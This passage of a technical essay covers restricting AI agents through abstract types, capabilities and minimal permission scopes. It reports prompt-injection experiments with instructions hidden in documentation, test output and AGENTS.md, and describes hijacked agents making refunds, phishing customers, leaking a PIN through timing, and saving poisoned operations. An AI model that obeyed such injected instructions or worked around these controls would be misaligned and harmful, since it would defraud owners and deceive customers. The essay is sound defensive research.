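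The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug. One agent coordinated the repair, another ran the tests, a third edited the code and a fourth checked the result. Bouras and colleagues hid instructions in five places, including the project's documentation, code comments and test output. They ran each combination of project and hiding place three times with the model qwen3.5-flash, for 75 runs with each kind of protection.

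| Protection | Attack carried out | Bug repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One set of permissions per task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, separate permissions per agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions was almost useless, because the attacks asked for ordinary things such as changing a file in the project. Permissions for the whole task helped only somewhat. Some agent has to edit the code, so if all the agents share one set of permissions, the agent that reads a poisoned test result can also edit the code, which CapScope prevents.

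The model tried to carry out the attack in 34 of CapScope's 75 runs, so these runs did test the permissions. Three attacks succeeded, all through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that such attacks can still succeed if a permission is wider than the job requires, or if the hostile text influences which permissions the coordinating agent passes on.

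Agents took more than twice as long with CapScope as with no protection, partly because they kept retrying actions it had blocked. Only two of the seven failed repairs with CapScope happened because the task's permissions left out something the agents needed.

### Testing what an agent can build

Nearly all these experiments count leaks or forbidden actions. One measures control over the values an agent can create, which is what abstract types do best. Zhou and colleagues gave agents 100 computer science topics and asked for a bibliography on each. In ELBA, every entry had to be a `Trusted Bib` fetched from DBLP. The comparison was an ordinary agent with a web search tool that wrote its entries as text. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 5.

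An entry counted as invented if its authors, year or identifying number was wrong. The ordinary agent invented 19 of 1,002 entries, and the ELBA agent invented none of 925. As with the leak tests, the type rule is better evidence than the count of zero that the ELBA agent does not invent entries, because under that rule a wrong entry could only come from DBLP or from a fault in the trusted code.

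The ordinary agent also made about four times as many calls to the model and read 65 times as much text, so here the restricted interface needed less computation as well as being safer. But nobody was attacking either agent, and the score doesn't measure whether the entries were relevant to the topic.

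## What harm can an agent do with permitted operations alone?

Suppose the agent cannot bypass the shop's refund type, because the compiler has no bugs, the agent's language has no escape hatches, and the agent has no other route to the payment system. The agent can then obtain only values in the reachable set, so every refund it makes is for 50 euros or less. It can still make 200 refunds of 50 euros each, for a total of 10,000 euros.

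### A daily budget

The limit in `make` is an invariant on each refund, and all 200 refunds satisfy it. To limit the total, the module has to remember what it has already paid out. In ML, the programmer can keep a budget of 500 euros in a memory cell:

```
val left = ref 50000

fun submit (order, cents) =
  if cents > !left then raise Refused
  else (left := !left - cents;
        PaymentSystem.pay (order, cents))
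```

Here `ref 50000` creates a cell that holds 50,000 cents, `!left` reads the cell, and `:=` changes it. The signature doesn't list `left`, so code outside the module can't refill the budget. Each call deducts the payment from the budget before making it, and makes no payment if the budget is too small, so total payments can never exceed 500 euros. The argument is again Morris's induction, applied to the module's memory instead of to a single refund.

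Small changes to this code would let the agent exceed the budget. If `make` subtracted the refund from the budget instead of `submit`, the agent could submit the same refund many times and reduce the budget only once. If `submit` paid the refund before subtracting it, an error between the two steps would leave the budget unchanged, and the agent could try again. The 1-cent minimum in `make` now matters too, because without it a refund of minus 9,000 euros would add 9,000 euros to the budget.

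The cell also resets to 500 euros whenever the program restarts, and if two copies run at once, each has its own cell. A real shop would keep the amount in its database and lock it during each payment.

Even a correct budget only slows an attacker down. Someone who controls the agent unnoticed for 30 days can take 15,000 euros. On each of those days, genuine customers may also find the budget already spent.

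### Single-use tickets

The shop could also limit the number of payments. Its order system could issue one ticket for each lost parcel, and `submit` could demand a ticket:

```
val submit : ticket * refund -> unit
```

No listed operation returns a ticket, so the agent has only the tickets it receives. If each ticket works only once, ten tickets allow at most ten payments. This limit fails if the agent decides which parcels count as lost, because it can then get as many tickets as it wants.

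ML doesn't stop a program from using a value twice, so each ticket has to contain a cell that `submit` marks as used. In a language with linear types, the compiler does this job. A program must use every value of a linear type exactly once, so the compiler rejects the second of these lines:

```
submit (t, r);
submit (t, r);
```

Rust has a similar rule for most of its types, except that a program may leave a value unused. The compiler finds the mistake before any money moves, but it checks only one program, so if the agent sends its ticket to a separate refund server, that server has to record which tickets it has already accepted.

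Making the refunds themselves linear, so that each can be submitted only once, would help less, because the agent could still create and submit a thousand separate refunds. Single use limits the total only when outside code can't create the values. Odersky and colleagues leave rate limits in TACIT, their Scala system, to future work, and suggest attaching them to the library that supplies the agent's capabilities.

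### Finding a hidden PIN

Permitted operations can also reveal a value that the agent isn't supposed to know. Suppose the shop stores each customer's four-digit PIN as an abstract type with one observer:

```
val less : pin * int -> bool
```

The agent can halve the range of possible PINs with each question, as it could with OCaml's `compare`. With 10,000 possible PINs, it needs 14 questions in the worst case, because 10,000 is between 2¹³ (8,192) and 2¹⁴ (16,384).

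A login needs only a test for equality, which reveals much less per question. Finding the PIN could take 9,999 guesses, but a program can make that many in seconds. The usual defence is to count failed attempts and lock the device after a few, as *On the Security of PKCS #11* (Clulow, 2003) describes in its study of devices that store cryptographic keys. The device should add to the count before it tests the PIN, and subtract only if the PIN is right. Otherwise an attacker might cut the power before the device records a failure. However, the lock also lets anyone shut out the owner by entering wrong PINs on purpose.

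Non-interference is the property that rules out such leaks altogether. It means that changing the secret never changes a program's public result. For every program and any two secrets:

```
result (program, secret₁) = result (program, secret₂)
```

Reynolds's abstraction theorem shows when an abstract type has this property. Let R relate two PINs that the agent must not be able to tell apart. The theorem requires every observer to give the same answer for related PINs:

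```
R(p, q)  implies  less (p, n) = less (q, n)  for every n
```

If p is 1234 and q is 1235, the two answers differ when n is 1235. The same happens for any two different PINs, so R can relate a PIN only to itself, and the theorem guarantees no secrecy. Without `less`, R can relate all PINs to one another, and every program gives the same result whatever the PIN. An observer that returns only whether the PIN is even would allow partial secrecy, since R could relate all even PINs to one another and all odd PINs to one another.

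A login can't satisfy non-interference, because its answer has to depend on the PIN. Tallam and Miller therefore allow secrets to affect public output through approved channels. The designer must then work out how much each channel reveals. An agent that gets k yes-or-no answers can see at most 2ᵏ different sequences of answers, so it can settle on at most 2ᵏ different PINs. If all 10,000 four-digit PINs are equally likely, three answers give it at most an 8 in 10,000 chance of settling on the right one.

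### Timing and programs that never finish

Non-interference, as usually stated, concerns a program's results and ignores how long it runs. TACIT's types don't cover running time either. An agent can apply a pure function to a `Classified` PIN but has no operation like `less`. It could write:

```
def spin(): Int = spin()
pin.map(p => if p < 5000 then spin() else 0)
```

The compiler accepts the function because it has no side effects. If the PIN is 5000 or more, the second line finishes at once. Otherwise, it runs until something stops it. The agent learns which happened, and 14 such runs reveal the whole PIN. A time limit doesn't help if the agent can see which runs the server cut off.

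Tallam and Miller suggest taking precise clocks away from untrusted code, adding random delays, or making every sensitive operation take as long as its slowest case. Taking away clocks does little here, because the software around the agent can time the server's replies. Random delays make each measurement less reliable, but an attacker can average many of them. The third option is the most dependable. The server would reply only when the time limit expires, and would send the same reply whether or not the function had finished. With a ten-second limit, even a simple operation like counting the letters in a contract would take the full ten seconds.

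### Two permitted calls that revealed a key

The best-documented failure of permitted operations involves hardware security modules, tamper-resistant machines where banks and governments keep cryptographic keys. PKCS#11, first proposed in 1995, is a standard interface for these machines, smartcards and USB tokens. A program that uses it receives only a handle for each key and has the device do the encryption. According to the standard, keys marked sensitive "cannot be revealed in plaintext off the token".

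The owner sometimes needs to back up a key or move it to another device. For this the standard has an operation called wrap, which encrypts one stored key with another and returns the result. It also has an ordinary decrypt operation for messages. Clulow showed that a program could combine the two:

```
c = wrap(k1, using k2)        returns k1 encrypted with k2
x = decrypt(c, using k2)      returns k1 itself
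```

The program used valid handles and did not break any encryption. Each key has a list of roles, such as wrapping and decrypting, and the standard let one key have both. The device could not detect that the "message" in the second call was a key.

Trying to prove by Morris's induction that the device never returns a sensitive key in readable form would have exposed the fault. The wrap operation preserves this property because it returns only encrypted keys. The proof fails at decrypt, which may be given a key that wrap encrypted earlier and would return it in readable form. A reviewer who considered either operation alone, with its normal purpose in mind, could easily have approved it.

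Preventing the attack took several attempts. In *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11*, Delaune, Kremer and Steel wrote a description of the interface for a model checker, a program that searches all the states a system can reach. They added one rule at a time and ran the search again after each addition.

| Rule added | Attack found next |
|---|---|
| None | Wrap the secret key, then decrypt it |
| No key may both wrap and decrypt | Encrypt a key of one's own, have the device unwrap and store it, then wrap the secret key with it |
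| No key may both encrypt and unwrap | Wrap a key with itself and unwrap it to get a second handle, then wrap with one handle and decrypt with the other |
| No key may both wrap and unwrap | None, with up to four handles per key |

The roles also had to be permanent, because otherwise a program could wrap with a key, change that key's role, and then decrypt with it. When Delaune and colleagues added public-key encryption to the model, attacks reappeared, and the researchers needed more rules to prevent them.

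Real devices had the same problem. *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues, 2010) describes Tookan, a tool that works out which operations a device supports, searches for an attack, and carries it out on the device. Of the 17 commercial devices tested, nine were vulnerable and the other eight had severely restricted functions. According to the research group's website, secgroup, every device able to wrap sensitive keys was open to some attack. For six of the devices listed there, the first fault Tookan found was that the device returned a sensitive key on request, which the standard forbids, so not all of these failures came from combining permitted operations.

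Bortolozzo and colleagues also published a fix that restricts each key to a few fixed combinations of roles. It needed no new cryptography, and they built it into a software simulator of such a device. *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (Focardi and Luccio, 2021) reports that the latest version of the standard still gave no guidance on preventing these attacks. The paper's solution leaves the interface unchanged. Applications may call every operation, but only special accounts may create and approve the keys that wrap other keys. If an attacker takes over an application, the sensitive keys stay secret as long as the owner has marked them to be wrapped only with approved keys.

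The shop could make the same kind of mistake. One operation might change the email address on an order, and another might send the customer's receipt to that address. Both are useful, but together they let an agent send any customer's name and home address to a stranger.

### Operations that accept any text

A single operation can also be so general that the types around it hardly matter:

```
val run   : string -> string
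val query : string -> string
val email : customer * string -> unit
```

The first runs a command on the shop's computer, the second sends a query to its database, and the third writes to a customer. The compiler treats all strings alike, so it can't distinguish a command that lists files from one that calls the payment system, or a query that counts orders from one that copies the customer table. An agent with `run` or `query` can write programs in a second language that the type checker never examines.

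When TACIT lets an agent start external programs, its guarantee depends on which commands are approved, and whether a command is safe depends on which files the agent can write. Odersky and colleagues give `git diff` and `sbt` as examples of safe commands, but both can be unsafe. `sbt` builds Scala projects by running build instructions that are themselves Scala code in the project's folder, so an agent that may edit those files and run `sbt` can run nearly anything. `git diff`, which shows changes to files, starts another program if the repository's settings name one.

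The `email` operation limits who receives a message but not its content. A hijacked agent could write to a customer, "Your refund failed. Please reply with your card number." The customer would have good reason to believe the message because it really comes from the shop.

Misleading text can also harm the agent's owner. Tallam and Miller describe a PDF containing an instruction, formatted like a system message, to forward the file to an outside address. An agent that summarises the PDF may repeat the instruction, and an employee may obey it. They suggest that a second model check all output for suspicious instructions, noting that such models are over 90 per cent accurate at spotting contradictions on standard tests. Those tests don't consist of messages that an attacker has rewritten until they pass, so the figure is weak evidence of security. Narrower operations, such as fixed message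 templates, would rule out more of these attacks.

### The confused deputy

In the PDF case, the employee is a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing file at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the compiler incident.

The operators gave the compiler permission to write to a system folder so that it could store usage statistics there, and the billing file was in the same folder. Hardy points out that the code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission, and that person could have noticed this only by checking every place where the compiler wrote a file.

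Tymshare first added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. The episode convinced Hardy that capabilities were necessary.

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, show the difference between passing a name and passing a capability in two Unix commands that both copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
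```

`cp` receives two names, so it needs access to every file the user might name. In the second line, the user's command shell opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open, so `cat` needs no other access. (On an ordinary Unix system it has the access anyway.)

An agent's tools are often built like `cp`. Suppose the shop has an operation that takes a file's name as text and emails the file to a customer. The mail server can read every file, but the agent can't. An attacker who persuades the agent to supply the name of the password file will receive the passwords. If the operation required a capability for the file, the agent could send only files it already had access to. Similarly, the order system could include the order number in each ticket it issues, and `submit` could refuse a refund for any other order.

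### Permission and authority

In such cases the agent's authority exceeds its permissions, because it can cause effects through others. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Alice has permission to read a file and sends copies to Bob, so Bob has authority to read the file but not permission. His authority depends on how Alice behaves, so a list of permissions can't show it.

To find the agent's authority, the owner has to look beyond the signature to what the refund module does with each call, what the payment system does next, and how employees react to the agent's messages. Miller and Shapiro note that it's unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. An agent that may only send emails has almost no privilege if privilege means permission, but may have a great deal if it means authority.

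Miller's later thesis defined permission and authority informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions that distinguish what a program can do now from what it may eventually be able to do.

### Can a tool list everything the agent could do?

A tool could work out the reachable set in advance and search it for anything harmful, and this works well for some interfaces. The shop's refunds don't need a search, because the code of `make` already describes them all.

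Delaune and colleagues carried out such a search for PKCS#11, where a program's earlier calls affect what it can do next. They gave the model three ordinary keys and at most two public-key pairs, with a few handles each. They used a true-or-false variable for each thing the attacker might know and each role a key might have. The largest models had 128 variables, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations. Their model checker can process large sets of combinations together, and each search took between two seconds and ten and a half minutes. But adding more handles often used up the computer's four gigabytes of memory.

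They needed a fixed number of keys for a deeper reason too. If a program can create new keys without limit, the general problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. A very small signature shows why:

```
type machine
val start : machine
val step  : machine -> machine
```

Suppose `start` is a computer with unlimited memory that is about to run a fixed program, and `step` carries out one instruction. The reachable set contains a halted computer if and only if the program eventually halts. A tool that could always determine whether a value is reachable would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve.

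We can still calculate how permissions will spread in some systems. A well-known 1976 result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman shows that the question is undecidable for some sets of rules, but researchers have proved it decidable for at least three real protection systems. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the 1976 result as covering every system.

A tool can also give an approximate answer by ignoring what programs do and checking only whether any chain of permissions connects the agent to the payment system. If there is no chain, the agent can't reach it. If there is one, the agent might be able to reach it, and someone has to look more closely. By contrast, any attack found by a search with a fixed number of keys is real within the model, but the search may miss an attack that needs an extra key.

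A proof can avoid both errors for a particular interface. Focardi and Luccio used the Tamarin prover to show that their arrangement of accounts keeps sensitive keys secret for any number of users, keys and sessions. The proof covers the main part of PKCS#11 and assumes that the people who manage the wrapping keys follow the rules.

All these methods need a precise description of the harm. A model checker can work with "a sensitive key leaves the device" but not with "a customer is misled". Using only lowercase letters and spaces, an agent can write more than 10⁷¹⁵ different emails of 500 characters. A short program could in principle list them all, but it couldn't mark the misleading ones, because whether "your parcel is on its way" is misleading depends on where the parcel is.

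## How small can the interface be made, and what does that cost?

The shop's agent answers emails about refunds, changes of address and whether a kettle is in stock. If a single interface covers all of these, the agent can pay refunds even while it is answering the question about the kettle, and an attacker who hijacks it with that email can make it pay one. The owner could write a separate interface for each kind of email, or even for each email, but writing them would take time that the agent was supposed to save.

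Companies have the same problem with their staff. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes that they settled for granting access by job role because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that a program can read, so the program could work out the permissions each time. For now, companies typically give an agent every tool its role might ever need, according to Noyan in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*.

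Ordinary apps also request more access than they need. *OAuthHub* (2026) analysed 62 apps that connect to Google accounts. The scheduling service Doodle needs to check when its user is free and to create events, but it requests permission to download whole calendars and edit any event in them.

### Calculating the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to choose the agent's permissions. Services such as Gmail already group their operations into scopes, bundles that a user can grant to an outside app. MiniScope uses each service's documentation to determine which operations each scope allows. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope searches for the set of scopes that covers it with the lowest total weight, where a scope weighs more if it allows more operations. It then prompts the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't yet have.

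Suppose the shop's software came with three scopes:

```
refunds     look up order, make refund, cancel refund
messages    look up order, email customer, delete email
support     look up order, make refund, email customer,
            change address
```

The agent plans to make a refund and email the customer. Taking the narrowest scope for each step gives `refunds` and `messages`, which together allow five different operations, while `support` alone allows four. To avoid such mistakes, MiniScope solves an integer program, in which each scope is 1 if the agent gets it and 0 if not:

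```
minimise    3·refunds + 3·messages + 4·support
such that   refunds  + support ≥ 1     (covers the refund)
            messages + support ≥ 1     (covers the email)
```

The solution is to grant `support`, at a cost of 4 instead of 6. Real services often offer such a choice. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

But `support` lets the agent change a customer's address, while the other two scopes instead let it cancel refunds and delete emails. Neither choice contains the other, so "the smallest interface" is ambiguous here. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem and notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. A shop that has lost parcels to false addresses might well prefer the five operations to the four. Zhu and colleagues allow for other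 weightings, but then someone has to decide how bad each operation is.

Asking a language model to choose the scopes worked less well. In tests on ten real services, using model-written requests, commercial models such as GPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the solver in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and two open-source models did so in 20 to 34 per cent. On tasks involving several services, one open-source model's choices allowed on average 2.19 times as many operations as the solver's. The solver added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may choose better. However, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time.

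Zhu and colleagues also ran their solver on the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only reading, which needs 32 operations, but requested permission for 50, including deleting emails. ChatGPT's Notion connector requested permission for 32 operations but needed only 13.

MiniScope depends on the user to notice a bad request. In one example, an email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope asks for full access to the mailbox, and the user can refuse. But in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18 and 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious they were, and people who see that many prompts may stop reading them. MiniScope also offers no protection within a scope, so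 an agent with permission to send email can send anything to anyone.

### Restricting the code behind the tools

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts the tools themselves. Many agents get their tools from small server programs published by strangers, and these programs usually run with all the permissions of the person who started them. In one attack, a server advertised as looking up places on Google Maps secretly contacts a different address.

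AgentBound gives each server a manifest that lists its permissions, drawn from a set of 18 such as reading files or using the network. The user fills in the folders and web addresses, and the server then runs in a container that blocks everything else. This adds 0.6 milliseconds on average.

Language models can write the manifests from a server's source code. One model drafts five versions, and a stronger model merges them. Bühler and colleagues did this for 296 popular servers, using two vocabularies, for $99.25, or about 17 cents a manifest. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9 per cent correct without changes. That figure may be too high, because developers can easily overlook a superfluous permission, whereas a missing one breaks the server.

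In the shop, a manifest could stop a compromised refund module from contacting anything except the payment system, but it couldn't express the 50-euro limit. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent misuse the manifest permits.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes two newer systems that narrow permissions further. AgenTRIM filters the available tools at every step, and PAuth derives permissions from the wording of the user's request. That wording may be ambiguous, though, and a manipulated request can produce permissions that are too broad. The survey also criticizes the lack of an agreed way to compare such systems, and recommends that researchers report wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users alongside blocked attacks.

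### Two accounts from practice

*The best thing I did for my agents* (Saxton, 2026) describes a home computer system run by nine agents. They did most of their work through a command shell, because "allowing one more command was always quicker than building a tool". Saxton later took the shell away from the agent that manages the system's services and gave it a few narrow tools instead.

The underlying software had a setting that allowed restarts, but it also let the agent stop and kill services. Saxton left it off and built a restart tool that stops a service and then starts it again. The setting's name described only one of the three operations, so a reader of the permissions list would not have seen that it allowed the other two.

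Another fault involved a list of services that no agent may touch. The list held names, but the software also accepted a service's ID number or the first part of it, so an agent could have used the ID to reach a protected service. Saxton's tool now converts whatever the agent supplies into the official name before checking the list. An abstract type would make this step hard to forget. If the only constructor of a type `service` looked up the official name, no other operation could receive an unconverted ID.

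Saxton's update tool takes the version number that the owner approved and won't update if the available version has changed since. These safeguards require an extra read before each change, an extra lookup, and a test suite that has to run again whenever the list changes. Saxton reports no measurements, and this is one person's home system.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, and its access to live systems means it can do real damage. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) write that the team uses narrow permissions, short-lived passwords and human approval, but learned from a year in production that restriction is "only half the answer". If an agent needs approval for every meaningful action, a person is still operating the system one click at a time. The team keeps human review for irreversible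 actions with serious consequences.

For the rest, they assume that the agent will eventually do something wrong, and they put the controls in the surrounding software, where the agent can't inspect or change them. An abstract type follows the same principle, since the check in `make` is out of the agent's reach. Their argument also implies that an interface can be too narrow. If the agent constantly has to ask for help, its owner will be tempted to replace the interface with a much broader one.

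### What restricted interfaces did for human programmers

Google has given its own programmers restricted interfaces for more than a decade. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) explains the method with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a visitor becomes part of a database command. Google's database interface accepts commands only as values of a special type, `TrustedSqlString`, which programmers can make only by joining pieces of text from the program's source code. A visitor's input must be passed separately, as data, and the program doesn't compile if a programmer tries to paste that input into the command.

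Hundreds of applications use these interfaces, and nobody has reported an SQL injection fault in any of them for more than ten years. Google takes a similar approach to preventing cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser. The hundreds of web applications built on its protected frameworks average less than one cross-site scripting report a year between them.

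Kern's other main figure is the share of Android vulnerabilities caused by memory-safety bugs, which fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. That drop came from writing new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, so it is better evidence for strict languages than for specially designed types.

All these figures count reported faults, and Google had no comparison group. Still, ten years without a report across hundreds of applications is hard to explain by luck, because SQL injection is among the most common serious faults elsewhere.

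The method doesn't carry over directly to agents. Kern intends it for well-meaning programmers who make mistakes, and shows how a determined one could defeat it. That programmer could write a table with every character as a separate piece of source text, then use it to rebuild a visitor's input, character by character, as a "trusted" command. The reachable set of `TrustedSqlString` therefore contains every possible text. An agent wouldn't need the table, because it writes the source code and can type a harmful command there. For an untrusted author, the interface has to offer narrower operations, such as one that lists a single customer's orders.

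### Who writes the interface, and who checks it?

At Google, a small team of security experts maintains the libraries and checks for thousands of programmers. Anyone who needs a risky operation that the libraries don't cover must get the code onto a central list, and the experts review it first. Kern writes that this works only if programmers almost never need such a review.

TACIT, the Scala system for agents, divides the work in a similar way. Odersky and colleagues estimate that the shared library takes about 1,000 lines, which someone who knows Scala's capture checking well has to write once. Each new field of work, such as airline bookings, needs a few hundred more, about as many as the tool descriptions they replace. An individual task may need very little. In the classified contracts example, the task-specific part names one document database and one output file. Fitting an interface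 to each task therefore takes little work once the other layers exist. Agents can draft the lines for a new field from existing tool descriptions, but a person has to review the draft before an agent uses it.

That review matters because the module is trusted code. A careful reader can work through Morris's induction by hand for a module as short as the shop's. Google relies mostly on informal arguments of this kind, and Kern reserves full formal proof for cases where such arguments don't give enough confidence.

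Formal proof may soon be practical for more modules. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which try to crash a library by feeding it unusual inputs, and Claude proved that no input could crash it.

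EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that the program never crashes, mishandles memory or fails one of its own built-in checks. The proofs cover only 239 fuzz tests, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports about 180 million lines of proof for the prover Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. No person will read that much, so users depend on Rocq to check it.

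A proof of this kind would show that the shop's module never crashes. It wouldn't catch a typo such as 50000 for 5000 unless the test checked the amount and the check itself had the right figure. The test also needs to cover everything an agent might do. A typical fuzz test calls a library in one fixed way, while an agent can call `make` and `submit` in any order. If the shop wrote a test that treats its input as a list of calls, the proof would cover every sequence that fits into 64 megabytes.

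Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the compression format zlib follows the published standard, according to OpenNET. This proof is closer to what the shop needs, because it compares the code with a written description of what the code should do. That description already existed for zlib, but the shop would have to write its own.

### When the agent needs a new operation

Capable agents may need open-ended tools, because nobody can list in advance everything a useful agent will have to do. For example, an agent repairing a cloud service may need a command that no designer anticipated. The service stays down if the interface lacks that command, but an interface that includes a general command shell no longer restricts the agent much.

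A compromise is to let the interface grow. The agent reports that an operation is missing, a person reviews a proposed addition, and the module's author adds it to the signature. The Model Context Protocol already recommends that agents start with minimal permissions and request more when necessary. How well this works depends on how often agents need new operations. Google's experience suggests that requests can become rare once the libraries are mature, but Saxton's suggests that people take shortcuts while requests are frequent.

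A new operation is easier to review if the author has written down the module's invariant. In Morris's induction, each constructor is a separate case, so a new constructor adds one case and the old ones remain valid. Without a written invariant, the reviewer has to consider the new operation in combination with all the others, because two operations that look safe separately may be harmful together, as wrap and decrypt are in PKCS#11.

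An agent might also add operations itself. Whether this is safe depends on where the new code goes. Here is an operation that an agent could write outside the refund module:

```
fun refundAll orders =
  List.app (fn order =>
    Refund.submit (Refund.make (order, 4900))) orders
```

It saves the agent some typing but can't produce any new kind of refund. Every refund it handles comes from `make`, so it was already in the reachable set. The same holds for any operation built only from existing ones, however long or complicated, because the agent could have made the same calls one at a time. Now suppose the agent could add a line inside the module and list it in the signature:

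```
fun makeAny (order, cents) = (order, cents)
```

Code inside the module can treat a refund as a pair, so the compiler accepts this line, and the reachable set now includes every amount. An agent that can write code inside the module has no fixed interface, so the limit of 50 euros is no stronger than a written instruction.

*Trident* (2026) applies the safe version of this idea to permissions. At the start of each task, a model picks policy templates from a fixed library. It can narrow the templates but can't widen them or write new ones, so even a bad choice stays within what the library allows. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay "at most $2,500", the model can lower the template's limit to that amount.

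Building on existing operations can even make an interface smaller. Saxton's restart tool stops a service and then starts it, so an agent with only this tool can't choose to leave a service off. Likewise, if the shop gave an agent `refundAll` but not `make` or `submit`, the agent could pay only refunds of exactly 49 euros.

Operations that an agent saves for later need more care. A hijacked agent could save a version of `refundAll` that adds the attacker's order to every list. An agent that hasn't been hijacked might later use it, perhaps with a larger budget or access to other customers' orders. Each refund would still be within the limit. The shop can prevent this by deleting saved operations at the end of each session, or by having a person review the ones it wants to keep.
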